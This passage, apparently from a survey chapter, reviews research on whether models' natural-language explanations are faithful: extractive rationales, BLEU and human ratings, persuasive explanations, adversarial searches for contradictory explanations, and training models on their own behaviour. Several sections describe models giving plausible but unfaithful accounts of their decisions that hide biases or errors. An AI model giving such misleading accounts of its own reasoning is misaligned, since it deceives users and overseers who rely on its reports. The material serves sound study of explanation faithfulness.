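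Jacovi and Goldberg's case study is a kind of extractive rationale. One module, the selector, marks some of the input words, and a second, the predictor, predicts the label from those words alone. Researchers had considered the marked words faithful by design because nothing else reaches the predictor. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary review that calls a film about the history of Iran interesting but says the writer was disappointed that it was so short. Suppose "Iran" often appears in negative reviews and the selector has learned to mark the words that people would mark. People avoid giving "Iran" as a reason, so the selector can classify the review as negative because of "Iran" and then pass only "disappointed" to the predictor. A reader would take the error for an innocent misreading of "disappointed" and miss the model's bias against Iran.

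They also trained a classifier on only the positions of the marked words. For one system, it guessed the label of film reviews correctly 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This shows that the marks carried information that no reader would look for in them, but it does not prove that the predictor used the positions.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that plausibility is a goal of the explainer, not something the reader needs. Readers want to understand the decision, whether or not it is right, but pursuing plausibility means trying to persuade them. Jacovi and Goldberg consider this an ethical problem, especially when the decision is wrong. They propose letting the model decide from the full text first, then selecting words and verifying that the model makes the same decision from those words alone. The selected words are then presented only as evidence for a decision already made.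 The same check would reveal little about e-SNLI explanations, because their wording usually gives the label away and almost any of them could pass.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that for decisions such as bail or medical treatment, developers should use models that people can understand directly instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. Rudin mainly criticized explaining a model with a second one that approximates its predictions. If the second model disagrees with the original in 10% of cases, users cannot know which explanations to trust. Even if it agrees almost everywhere, it may use different features. Most models that predict whether a released prisoner will be rearrested use age and criminal history but not race. Since these are correlated with race, an explanation model could reproduce the predictions well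 with the rule that a person will be arrested "because they are black". Rudin thinks the news organization ProPublica made this kind of mistake when it approximated COMPAS, a proprietary tool used in US courts, with a model that depended on race. Such an explanation may report a bias that the original model does not have, whereas the explanation in the "Iran" example hides a bias.

A developer who adds an explanation model has to troubleshoot two models instead of one. Rudin's alternative for predicting arrests is a single model with three rules about age and past crimes. It is as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

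The criticism partly applies to generated rationales. The explanation models Rudin criticizes at least learn from the black box's own predictions, whereas the e-SNLI generator learns from sentences about gold labels. But the generator in a joint model shares an encoder with the classifier, so it is not entirely separate. Rudin's alternative is also hard to transfer to pairs of English sentences, because the claim that simple models are about as accurate as complex ones is mainly about structured data with meaningful variables, such as a person's age.

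Rudin also argues that a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model, so the original model would be unnecessary. This is true of an explanation that covers everything a model does. But an explanation of a single prediction can be accurate while leaving out most of the model, as in "without the word 'sleeping', the answer would have been different."

### In defense of justification

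Ehsan and colleagues wrote that in their Frogger rationales they traded an accurate view of the agent's decisions for real-time answers that non-experts can understand. They hoped that users would be more confident in the system and more willing to use it. They added that other methods may have to supplement the rationale if someone needs a deeper technical explanation.

Lipton gives an example of reasons that are useful without revealing a mechanism. A doctoral student asks an advisor where to submit a paper. If the advisor only names a conference, the student can't combine this with what she already knows. Reasons would help her do so, even though they don't describe how the advisor's brain works. A sentence about a guitar is useful in the same way. Anyone can check it against the premise and the hypothesis, and if it is correct, it supports the label no matter how the network arrived at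 it.

This defense works best when somebody wants to contest a decision. Lipton suggests that explanations for this purpose should present clear reasoning based on falsifiable claims, and that there should be a way to challenge those claims and change the decision if they prove false. Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan and generates the sentence "The applicant missed three payments last year." The applicant can produce bank statements showing that this is false. If the bank treats the sentence as its grounds for the refusal, it has to reconsider, even if the model never used the payment record. But if the bank merely corrects the record and runs the model again, a refusal that depended on the applicant's address will stand, and the generator can supply another reason. The justification meets Lipton's second condition only if people at the bank take responsibility for it.

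The defense fails for debugging, because a developer who reads the sentence about the guitar will think that the classifier compares the premise with the hypothesis, and will not look for a shortcut. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that developers want to know whether a model used the wrong part of the input or drew the wrong conclusion from the right part, because the two faults need different repairs, but developers cannot tell which fault occurred from a justification written to fit the label.

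Bias is even harder to detect, because people avoid citing disreputable reasons, and a generator trained on their sentences will leave them out too. It can also leave out reasons that are dangerous to act on. Lipton mentions a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients who also had asthma. These patients had died less often because they received more aggressive treatment, so using the model to decide who needs treatment could have deprived them of it. A generator trained on doctors' explanations would probably not name asthma as a reason for low risk. It might instead mention the patient's age or normal blood pressure. Those reasons could be true and medically sensible, which would make the fault harder to find than if there were no explanation.

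### Training on the model's own behavior

*Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a general version of the argument from the loss. Standard training scores each output of a language model separately. Supervised training compares the output with a reference text, and reinforcement learning gives it a reward. Neither method checks whether what a model says about its behavior is consistent with what it does on other inputs, so rewarding explanations that raters like would not solve the problem. Pres and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary training on enough data may produce this consistency, but they propose rewarding it directly.

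A simple way to do this is to keep the loss and change the target. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, used SNLI and two other classification datasets. They replaced each word $w$ of the input with a placeholder and measured how much the probability of the model's own prediction $\hat y$ fell:

$$I(w\mid x)=p(\hat y\mid x)-p(\hat y\mid x_{-w})$$

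In one version of the task, they trained the model to name the word with the largest fall, which would be "sleeping" for the imaginary classifier above. The faithful answer would then have the lowest loss, and a sentence about the guitar would have a high loss.

To test the models, Doi and colleagues removed the named word and checked whether the prediction changed. On SNLI, the share of answers that passed this test rose after training from 20% to 46% in a model with 7 billion parameters, and from 18% to 30% in one with 13 billion. Some improvement was likely, since the test resembles the training target. More than half of the answers still failed, partly because removing a single word often isn't enough to change a prediction. On another dataset, only 34% of a sample of the smaller model's training targets passed, which is why Doi and colleagues call their targets "pseudo-faithful".

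In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested a similar idea with multiple-choice questions that contained a hint such as "Hint: A". They recorded how a model answered with and without the hint, then trained a copy of it to predict whether and how the answer would change if someone removed the hint. Training raised the share of exactly correct predictions from 8.9% to 83.4%. A different model trained on the same records reached 58.1%, so the copy seems to have had an advantage over an outside observer. Nisbett and Wilson had made the same comparison with people. Li and colleagues still warn that users must check such self-descriptions with more rigorous methods in high-stakes cases.

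These records describe the model before its training, and explanation training may change how it behaves. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, therefore added a penalty for drifting from the original behavior. Some drift remained. Where the old and new behavior differed on the hint questions, the explanations matched the new behavior 79% of the time, although all the training labels described the old behavior. They then copied internal activations from one question to another at many points in the network. The effects on the answer and on the explanation had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in a model trained without the penalty. Shared computation can therefore link an explanation to an answer, as a shared encoder might have done in the e-SNLI model, but the strength of the link depends on the training. Each model in Guo and colleagues' study learned only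 one narrow task.

A model can also become more consistent with its explanations by changing its behavior. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) asked a model to state rules for when it refuses requests, and rewarded agreement between the rules and its responses. In one version, training changed the rules to fit the behavior, and another model's predictions of refusals based on those rules improved from 36% to 92%. In another version, training changed the behavior to fit the rules.

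These studies show that the argument based on the training loss applies to a particular choice of target, not to explanations in general. But most of their targets have a restricted form, such as one word or a prediction about a hint, which a computer can derive by running the model. A sentence like "Child does not imply daughter" is harder to derive this way.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, came closer to free text. They had an AI agent look for odd behavior in other models and edit the prompts to find the causes. In one case, the model Gemma 3 misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30.

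Karvonen and colleagues first trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether such an edit would change their behavior. The models improved on new cases and on unfamiliar kinds of prompts. Models trained to predict another model's behavior did so as well as that model itself. Unlike the study by Li and colleagues, this study therefore found no advantage for self-explanation.

Training on open-ended explanations worked less well. The agent had written the target sentences, and Karvonen and colleagues expected many of them to be partly wrong or incomplete. The resulting explanations helped weak models predict the explained model's behavior but misled strong ones with specific, confident claims that were often false.

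## Ratings by people and overlap with human wording

Between 2016 and 2021, most researchers scored generated explanations by asking people whether they were good, or by counting the words they shared with human-written ones. The reviews *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2021) and *Multimodal Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describe these as the usual methods for text and images. Both methods measure plausibility, though word overlap does so indirectly, through resemblance to what a person wrote.

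### Overlap with reference explanations

The standard overlap measure for e-SNLI was BLEU:

$$\text{BLEU}=\min\left(1,\,e^{1-r/c}\right)\left(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4\right)^{1/4}$$

Here $p_n$ is the share of $n$-word sequences in the generated text that also occur in the references, $c$ is the length of the generated text and $r$ is the length of the references. The first factor lowers the score of texts that are shorter than their references. Researchers usually multiply the result by 100.

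Camburu and colleagues used BLEU to compare their joint model's explanations with human ones. Each test pair in e-SNLI has three human explanations, so they scored the third against the other two and got 22.51. The model's explanations scored 22.40 against the same two. BLEU therefore did not distinguish the model's explanations from the human ones, although only about a third of the model's inspected explanations were correct, compared with about nine in ten in a sample of the human ones. The pipeline with attention scored higher, at 27.58, but more than a third of its inspected explanations were wrong. Camburu and colleagues concluded that BLEU was unreliable for this task.

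BLEU ranked the three models correctly, so it has some value. It fails as a way to compare models with people because there are many good explanations and each annotator writes only one. *e-ViL*, the benchmark by Kayser and colleagues, gives the example of a girl who is happy "because she has a big smile on her face" or "because her team just scored a goal." Both reasons can be right, but they share few words. A trained generator tends toward the most common reasons and phrases, so its explanations probably overlap more with the average annotator's than another annotator's would.

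WT5 exceeded the human score by even more, with a BLEU of 33.7 on e-SNLI. On CoS-E, explanations that Narang and colleagues wrote themselves scored 0.51, while WT5's scored 5.17. BLEU scores also depend on the software used to compute them. In *Does External Knowledge Help Explainable Natural Language Inference?*, Schuff, Yang and colleagues (2021) rescored WT5's e-SNLI explanations with another implementation of BLEU and got 29.0. The 4.7-point difference is almost as large as the one between the worst and best models of Camburu and colleagues.

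### How well the metrics agree with people

Clinciu, Eshghi and Hastie (2021), in *A Study of Automatic Metrics for the Evaluation of Natural Language Explanations*, tested whether other metrics do better. They asked 85 people to explain three diagrams of Bayesian networks, which show how events influence one another. In one diagram, a burglary or an earthquake can set off an alarm. Other participants rated the explanations from 1 to 7 for informativeness and clarity. The researchers dropped explanations that divided the raters, which left 142. They used top-rated explanations as references and calculated rank correlations between the metrics' scores and the ratings.

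Kayser and colleagues did the same for 3,566 generated explanations of answers about images. Both studies included two newer metrics that use the language model BERT. BERTScore compares words by the similarity of their vectors, so a synonym can count as a match, and BLEURT is a network trained to imitate human judgments of text.

| Metric | Diagrams, informativeness | Diagrams, clarity | Images, all datasets | VQA-X only | VCR only |
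|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| METEOR | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| BERTScore | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| BLEURT | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

None of these correlations is high. A correlation of 0.29 accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in how people rank the explanations. The correlations are highest on VQA-X, where many explanations are predictable, and lowest on VCR, whose questions about film scenes invite speculation and allow many different answers.

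In an example from Clinciu and colleagues, "The alarm is triggered by a burglary or an earthquake" received 7 out of 7 for both qualities but a BLEU score of zero. It had no three-word sequence in common with the reference, which made one of the four shares in the formula zero and therefore their product zero. Even when the researchers counted only single words, the sentence scored lower than "The harvest and subsidy contribute to the cost, cost then buys??", which raters considered poor.

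Overlap with human wording may mostly reflect the quality of the language. In *Explanation Regeneration via Information Bottleneck* (2022), BLEU and BERTScore agreed well with human ratings of grammar but not with ratings of whether an explanation was sufficient or concise. Results also vary with the subject. For explanations of why a post is hateful, *Chain of Explanation* (2022) reports a correlation of 0.5 between BLEURT and informativeness, higher than in either study above.

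Schuff and colleagues tested whether readers notice large differences in BLEU. Crowd workers judged the output of seven models and the human explanations on 100 e-SNLI pairs, with 500 ratings for each source. The best and worst models were ten BLEU points apart, but their ratings did not differ significantly for explanation correctness, label correctness, grammar or use of commonsense knowledge. The human explanations ranked in the lower half on all four. The models may still have differed in quality, but a large difference would probably have shown up in the ratings. Schuff and colleagues suggest that e-SNLI may no longer distinguish between strong models.

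### Asking people whether an explanation supports the answer

Narang and colleagues considered human judgment the most reliable test of whether an explanation supports a prediction. They chose 100 examples from each dataset and, for each one, showed five crowd workers the input, the predicted label and the explanation. The workers said whether the explanation supported the label, and an explanation counted as good if most of the five said it did. The researchers included a question with a known answer in every batch of ten and replaced the ratings of workers who got it wrong.

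On e-SNLI, WT5's explanations passed in 90 cases and the human ones in 78. On CoS-E, WT5's passed in 30 cases and the human ones in 16. The CoS-E result reflects the poor quality of the dataset more than the skill of the model. For example, the human explanation for a question about Little Sarah, who thinks that boys have cooties, is "american horror comedy film directed."

Kayser and colleagues designed a more careful procedure to compare four models on three datasets. For each model and dataset, they selected 300 examples that the model had answered correctly. Three annotators first answered each question, and the researchers discarded the ratings of those who got it wrong. The annotators then judged whether a human explanation and a generated one each justified the answer, without knowing which was which. They chose "yes", "weak yes", "weak no" or "no", scored as 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The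 table shows the average scores multiplied by 100.

| Source of explanations | VQA-X | e-SNLI-VE | VCR | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | 65.4 | 59.6 | 52.7 | 59.2 |
| Wu and Mooney | 63.2 | 58.5 | 58.5 | 60.1 |
| RVT | 67.1 | 59.4 | 61.8 | 62.8 |
| e-UG | 71.5 | 68.9 | 65.1 | 68.5 |
| People | 84.5 | 76.2 | 77.3 | 79.3 |

Unlike WT5, all four models did worse than people. The benchmark team's own model, e-UG, scored highest. It gives the text generator GPT-2 detailed features of the image and the question. RVT, by Marasović and colleagues, also uses GPT-2, but in this comparison its only information about the image was a list of object labels. It still scored higher on average than the two older models, which had much richer image features. Kayser and colleagues attribute this to GPT-2's ability to write convincing explanations without relying much on the image. The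 bird watchers who ranked explanations of species labels had likewise ranked second a version that never received the photograph.

The annotators also marked what was wrong with each explanation. They found that 16% of e-UG's explanations misdescribed the image, compared with 25% for Park's model, and that about a quarter of each model's explanations did not sufficiently justify the answer. Ratings are good evidence on such matters because people can judge whether an explanation is grammatical, describes the image accurately, supports the answer and satisfies them.

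Raters cannot judge how the model reached its answer, because they see only the input, the answer and the explanation. A classifier that reacts to the word "sleeping" and one that compares the two sentences would get the same rating if they gave the same explanation. More raters or a better questionnaire would not change this. Kayser and colleagues left faithfulness to future work.

*ChatGPT Rates Natural Language Explanation Quality Like Humans* (2024) reports correlations of 0.64 to 0.89 between ChatGPT's and human ratings of informativeness and clarity. ChatGPT is a cheaper rater, but its ratings are based on the same visible text as human ratings.

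### Scores for explaining a wrong answer

Developers often most need explanations of a model's mistakes, but these methods exclude those explanations or give them low scores. Kayser and colleagues rated explanations only for correct answers. They calculated a model's overall score by multiplying its average rating by its accuracy, which amounts to giving every explanation of a wrong answer a zero. They described this as a simplification.

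An explanation can even score higher on overlap because it contradicts the model's own answer. In the earlier example of three men in hoods facing the camera, the joint model wrongly predicted "neutral", and its explanation was that the men need not be posing for a picture. The reference explanations support entailment, so if the model had kept its wrong label but generated the explanation that people who face a camera are posing, its BLEU score would probably have been higher.

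When people chose label A and a model predicts B, the model can generally score better by explaining A than by explaining B. A developer who selects models by this score will tend to favor those whose explanations hide their mistakes.

### Confidence in an agent that did not exist

In a 2019 study, Ehsan and colleagues asked 128 participants about more than the quality of the text. The participants watched five short videos of moves in the video game Frogger, each with three rationales. One was generated, one was the human rationale that three researchers had agreed was best for that move, and one was chosen at random from the human rationales. Half of the participants saw generated rationales based on the squares around the frog, and half saw generated rationales based on the whole board.

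Participants used a five-point scale to rate their agreement with four statements about each rationale: that it gave them confidence in the character's ability, seemed to come from a human, adequately justified the move, and helped them understand why the agent behaved as it did. Both kinds of generated rationale scored higher than the random ones on all four statements, but lower than the best human ones. The human rationales were rated lower when they appeared next to whole-board rationales, so participants were probably comparing the three texts rather than applying a fixed standard.

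In a second study, 65 other people compared the two generators directly. The whole-board version gave more confidence to 48 of them, and the narrow version to 15. Participants also preferred whole-board rationales when a robot had made a mistake (46 to 17) or done something unexpected (45 to 18). Some said the extra detail would help them understand the robot's reasoning and correct it.

However, the moves in the videos came from human players, so there was no agent whose reasoning the rationales could reveal. The participants' confidence and sense of understanding came from the text. Ehsan and colleagues wanted to know how people perceive rationales, so this doesn't invalidate the studies. But it shows that people can report understanding an agent even when the explanation has no connection to one.

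The participants' comments suggest that some judged whether a rationale helped them understand the agent by asking themselves whether they would have given the same reasons.

### Explanations tuned to persuade

*The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (Herman, 2017) warned about relying on human evaluation of explanations. It distinguishes descriptive explanations, which match the model as closely as their format allows, from persuasive ones, which give up some accuracy to suit the user. People trust and understand a model more easily if it fits their expectations. When those expectations are wrong, people can rate an explanation highly because it agrees with their mistake rather than because it describes the model accurately.

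Herman expected the problem to grow as the field developed. Researchers publish the methods that score best, and others build on them. If a method scores well partly because it appeals to users' biases, later methods will inherit that appeal even though no one chose it.

Herman proposed two remedies. One is to produce the most accurate explanation first and adapt it to the user in a separate step, as when a developer fits a decision tree 40 levels deep and then cuts it to 10. The other is to include the user's expectations openly in the training objective, with a term such as

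$$C_{\text{user}}\sum_i\left(y_{\text{user}}(x_i)-\hat y_{\text{expl}}(x_i)\right)^2$$

where $y_{\text{user}}(x_i)$ is the output the user expects for input $x_i$, $\hat y_{\text{expl}}(x_i)$ is the output the explanation predicts, and $C_{\text{user}}$, a number between 0 and 1, is how strongly users trust their own judgment over the explanation. A developer could then see how much accuracy the explanation gives up for agreement with the user.

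The paper reports no experiments and is mainly about simple models that approximate complex ones. Its remedies are hard to apply to generated sentences because they assume a developer can already measure how accurately an explanation describes the model.

### Ratings and usefulness to a second model

Kunz, Jirénius and colleagues (2022), in *Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility*, tested whether explanations that people rate higher are also more useful, as they should be if ratings measure quality in general. They used two versions of GPT-2, one that only generated explanations and one that also predicted the label. They then trained a BERT classifier to answer from the input and the explanations generated by one of the two versions.

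Three of the researchers rated 200 examples from e-SNLI and 200 from ECQA, the replacement for CoS-E. They answered five yes-or-no questions, including whether an explanation was factually correct and whether it gave a valid line of reasoning for the label. On ECQA, they judged 28.5% of the explanations from the explanation-only version to be valid, but only 10.7% of those from the version that also predicted labels. The classifier did about equally well with both, answering 46.0% and 46.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 33.8% without explanations.

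Kunz and colleagues suspect that false or irrelevant sentences sometimes contain useful hints. One question is about how an archaeologist felt when he saw artifacts he knew were fake, and "painful memories" is a wrong option. The explanation-only version wrote, "Painful memories is not a feeling." The other version wrote that a person who fears being embarrassed is called a bad person. This sentence makes little sense as an explanation, but the word "embarrassed" may have pointed the classifier toward a better option.

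An explanation that is useful to a classifier is not necessarily faithful either, so this experiment does not show which version gave more faithful explanations. The models were also small, and the second version's low ratings may partly reflect explanations it wrote for wrong labels. Still, the result shows that ratings are a poor substitute for measuring another property directly.

The e-SNLI results support the same conclusion. The researchers judged about two thirds of both versions' explanations valid, far more than on ECQA, yet the classifier's accuracy fell from 89.8% without explanations to 86.6% and 86.3% with them. The classifier had less room to improve on e-SNLI, but that does not explain why explanations with much better ratings lowered its accuracy.

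## Searching for explanations that contradict each other

A rater who judges one explanation at a time cannot notice when a model gives contradictory reasons for similar inputs. *Make Up Your Mind!* (Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues, 2019) searched for such contradictions automatically. Its test compares a model's explanations with each other, so it needs no gold labels or reference explanations.

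Camburu and colleagues call two explanations inconsistent if they give contradictory arguments about the inputs and predictions they accompany. Suppose a model answers questions about a photograph. To "Is there an animal in the image?" it answers "Yes", with the explanation "Because there is a dog in the image." To "Can you see a Husky in the image?" it answers "No", with the explanation "Because there is no dog in the image." These explanations contradict each other only if both questions are about the same photograph. Camburu and colleagues therefore divide each input into a context, which stays fixed, and a variable part, which the search can change. Here the photograph is the context and the question is the variable part. For NLI, they fixed the premise and varied the hypothesis. Some statements, such as "A woman is a person" and "A woman is not a person", conflict in any context.

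### How the search works

Camburu and colleagues tested the e-SNLI pipeline with attention, in which one network writes an explanation and another derives the label from it. Of the original e-SNLI models, it had the highest share of correct explanations. One of their examples has the premise "A guy in a red jacket is snowboarding in midair" and the hypothesis "A guy is outside in the snow." The pipeline predicted "entailment" and explained, "Snowboarding is done outside." The search for a contradiction has five steps:

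1. **Train a reverse model.** The pipeline's first network receives a premise and a hypothesis and writes an explanation. The reverse model receives a premise and an explanation and writes a hypothesis. It reproduced 32.78% of the test hypotheses word for word.
2. **List contradictory statements.** One rule deletes "not" or "n't" from the explanation, which does not apply here. Another uses the phrases that e-SNLI annotators tended to use for each label. "Snowboarding is done outside" fits the entailment template "X is Y". Putting the same X and Y into the contradiction template "X is not Y" gives "snowboarding is not done outside". Other templates give more statements, some of them ungrammatical.
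3. **Generate new hypotheses.** The reverse model receives the original premise with each statement from the list. For one of them, it wrote "The guy is outside."
4. **Query the pipeline.** Given the premise and this new hypothesis, the pipeline predicted "contradiction" and explained, "Snowboarding is not done outside."
5. **Compare.** The search keeps the pair if the new explanation exactly matches a statement on the list, as it does here.

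If $p$ is the premise, $\mathcal I_e$ is the list of statements that contradict the explanation $e$, and $R$ is the reverse model, the search computes $\hat h=R(p,\hat e)$ for each $\hat e\in\mathcal I_e$. It succeeds if the pipeline's explanation for $(p,\hat h)$ is also in $\mathcal I_e$.

Most attacks on language models at the time made small changes to an input or preserved its meaning. In this search, the new hypothesis can be quite different, as long as it is realistic, but the model has to output a specific sentence word for word, which is hard to achieve. In earlier work on summarization by Cheng and colleagues, an attack succeeded 99% of the time when the output had to contain one chosen word, but only 37% when it had to contain three.

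The rules in the second step need adapting to each task. For a self-driving car, Camburu and colleagues suggest replacing "green light" with "red light", which could reveal a model that generates the explanation "The car accelerates because there is a red light."

### What the search found

The researchers started from the 9,824 test pairs in SNLI and discarded the 2.6% whose explanations contained no negation and fit no template. They found 1,044 contradictions, but different new hypotheses often led to the same two explanations, so only 540 pairs of explanations were distinct. The researchers checked 100 of these by hand and judged 82% of the new hypotheses realistic. Most of the unrealistic ones repeated a word, as in "A kid is riding a helmet with a helmet on training." Applying the 82% to all 540 gives about 443 pairs, which they reported as a success rate of 4.51%.

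The 4.51% figure measures how often one crude search found a contradiction, not how likely a user is to see one. The search tried many statements for each test pair and chose hypotheses to provoke a conflict, which ordinary users do not do. But it missed any contradiction worded differently from the statements on its list, added negations only through the templates, and never changed a premise. The share of test pairs for which some realistic hypothesis would produce a contradiction could therefore be much higher.

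Some of the 443 pairs of explanations may not be contradictory. Camburu and colleagues assumed that moving an explanation into another label's template creates a contradiction, because a pair of sentences can have only one label. But "The man is not necessarily a prisoner", which fits a neutral template, is compatible with "The man is not a prisoner", which fits a contradiction template. They describe checking whether the hypotheses were realistic, but not whether the explanations contradicted each other.

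The researchers also looked for contradictions by hand and found none. They read the explanations for the first 50 test pairs, 20 random examples out of the 1,150 for "woman", and all 16 for "snowboarding". They also tried a few hypotheses that other researchers had written to confuse NLI models. When the premise mentioned a bird above water and the hypothesis a swan, the pipeline generated the explanation "Not all birds are a swan." With the two words swapped, it generated "A swan is a bird."

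In the doctoral thesis *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, Camburu (2020) presents the same method under the name InconsistVerif and concludes that the pipeline does not produce inconsistent explanations "in a frequent manner". The samples support this only roughly, because twenty explanations allow 190 pairwise comparisons, while all 1,150 would allow about 660,000.

### What a contradiction proves

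Camburu and colleagues conclude that a contradiction means an explanation does not describe how the model decided, the decision process is faulty, or both. The test does not show which of these is true. In the Husky example, the model may have recognized the dog when processing one question and missed it when processing the other. Both explanations would then be faithful, and the model's vision would be at fault. But the photograph might show a poodle that the model recognized both times. In that case, "No" would be the right answer to the question about the Husky, and only the explanation would be wrong.

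In the pipeline the researchers tested, the second network predicts the label from the explanation alone, and the wording of e-SNLI explanations usually indicates the label. An explanation with the opposite meaning will therefore usually come with a different label, and the labels differ in all eight published examples. The researchers mention in passing that their search is implicitly an attack on the label too, but they do not use this to decide between the two faults.

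This example suggests that the decision process was faulty. The pipeline had already labeled "A guy is outside in the snow" as entailed, so it could not consistently label "The guy is outside" as contradicted. One of the labels must be wrong, whatever the explanations mean. The second network derived the wrong label from "Snowboarding is not done outside" alone, so that sentence played a part in the decision.

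Sometimes the new label is defensible and only the reason is bad. For the premise "A hockey player in helmet", the pipeline labeled "A man is playing hockey" as neutral, which is reasonable because the player could be a woman. But it based that label on the explanation that a hockey player in a helmet "doesn't imply playing hockey", although it had earlier given the opposite reason for an entailment.

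The explanation could still be unfaithful at an earlier stage, because it does not show why the first network wrote "not" for one hypothesis and left it out for a very similar one. The second network may also have relied on the word "not" alone.

When a joint model outputs the label before the explanation, a contradiction between two explanations is harder to interpret, because a wrong label can cause a contradictory explanation. But if the two labels cannot both be right, the decision process is faulty, and if both are right, the problem is more likely in the explanations.

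A failure to find contradictions is weak evidence of faithfulness. *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (Le, Kurniawan and Lau, 2026) points out that a model can give a consistent explanation and still reach its answer by a different internal process. For example, the imaginary classifier that reacts to the word "sleeping" could always be paired with the explanation that nobody can play a guitar and sleep at the same time. That explanation would be consistent every time without describing how the classifier works.

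### Stronger models and an attempted remedy

Jang, Majumder and colleagues (2023), in *KNOW How to Make Up Your Mind!*, replaced the templates with rules that work on more than one dataset. Their negation rule adds "not" as well as deleting it. It also replaces an adjective or adverb with its opposite, or the last noun with an unrelated one, such as "human" with "plant". The replacements come from ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts and word relations. The researchers removed the errors they found in ConceptNet, such as "man" being listed as the opposite of "person".

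They ran both searches on WT5-base, a version of WT5 with 220 million parameters. On e-SNLI, the old search took 10 days, tried 24 million contradictory statements and found a contradiction for 2.19% of the test examples. The new search took 40 minutes, tried 88,000 statements and found a contradiction for 12.88%. The model was the same, so the sixfold difference came entirely from the search. This confirms that such percentages do not measure how often a model contradicts itself in ordinary use.

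Jang and colleagues also tried to reduce the contradictions. They retrieved a fact from ConceptNet for each entity in the fixed part of the input, then trained the models with these facts added to the input. The table shows the share of test examples for which the new search found a contradiction, and people's ratings of the explanations from 0 to 1. NILE is Kumar and Talukdar's NLI system, and CAGE is Rajani and colleagues' system for commonsense questions.

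| Model and dataset | Contradictions | With added facts | Rating | With added facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NILE, e-SNLI | 3.13% | 2.42% | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| WT5-base, e-SNLI | 12.88% | 11.45% | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| CAGE, CoS-E | 0.42% | 0.11% | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| WT5-base, CoS-E | 0.95% | 0.84% | 0.55 | 0.56 |

Jang and colleagues conclude that better explanations do not necessarily mean fewer contradictions. On CoS-E, WT5 had higher ratings than CAGE but also more contradictions, though the search found only 13 for WT5, so this comparison rests on very few cases. On e-SNLI, the higher-rated model had fewer contradictions. These results show that ratings cannot replace a search for contradictions, though ratings and contradictions may still be related.

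One of WT5's contradictions concerned a man riding a dirt bike through the air. The model labeled "A man is on a motorbike" as entailed and explained, "A dirt bike is a motorbike." It labeled "The man is riding a motorbike" as contradicted and explained, "A dirt bike is not a motorbike." The hypotheses mean almost the same thing, so the different labels show a faulty decision here too. But WT5 outputs the label first, so its second explanation may only justify a label that was already wrong.

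Another pair, from CAGE, suggests that the problem lies more in the explanations. The question was what a good interview might make a job applicant feel, and the answer was "hope" both times. With one set of alternatives, the explanation was that hope is the only thing that would cause you to feel hope, and with another, that it is the only thing that would cause you to feel fear. The answer is right in both cases, but the second explanation gives no reason for it. The two explanations are not strict opposites, so the new search has its own doubtful cases.

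After the researchers added the facts, the search no longer found a contradiction for 58% of the examples where it had found one before. However, about 20% of the examples where it now found a contradiction were new. The improvement was smallest where contradictions were most common: WT5's contradictions on e-SNLI fell by only about a ninth. When the added fact was that a dirt bike is a motorcycle, the model labeled both hypotheses as entailed and gave the same correct explanation for both. Many of the other facts were irrelevant. For an example about a family who feel ocean waves at their feet, the added fact was that feet have fingerprints, and WT5 still gave one explanation saying the waves imply that the family is at the beach and another saying they imply that it is not.

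The method makes explanations more consistent by giving the model facts, not by connecting the explanation more closely to the decision. A generator that wrote only true sentences about dirt bikes would never contradict itself about them, regardless of how the classifier used those sentences.

### Contradictions in large language models

Tests of large language models often compare an explanation with later answers instead of with another explanation. In *Towards Consistent Natural-Language Explanations via Explanation-Consistency Finetuning*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that explains that sparrows can fly because all birds can, but answers "no" when asked whether penguins can fly. They measured what share of a model's answers to related questions matched what a reader would expect from its explanation, using another language model as the reader. For LLaMA-2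 with 13 billion parameters, the average was 66.7% on four datasets.

Chen and colleagues then trained the model on generated examples in which the answers to related questions agreed with the first explanation. The average rose to 73.3% on these datasets, and from 76.1% to 79.4% on seven others. Training could resolve a conflict by changing either the explanation or the related answers. The original model had explained that television shows are typically cancelled after three seasons, but its other answers did not follow this generalization. They report that training made such explanations more precise. For a question about which of two films came out later, the explanation stayed almost the same, but the share of related answers that agreed with it rose from 6% to 95%. The original explanation gave the release years as 2014 and 2015, so the conflict came mainly from the related answers.

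*Cross-Examiner* (Villa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) automated the follow-up questions by extracting short statements from a model's explanation and turning them into yes-or-no questions. With the best version, 45% of attempts produced a question that at least two human judges gave full marks. This figure measures how good the questions are, not how often models contradict themselves.

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, report how often 15 models, most of them released in 2024 and early 2025, contradicted themselves. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions such as "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", and asked the models to reason step by step before answering. They removed pairs for which answering yes to both questions, or no to both, could be reasonable. Because they wrote the questions in advance instead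 of searching for each model's weak points, their figures are closer to an ordinary error rate than those of Camburu or Jang and colleagues.

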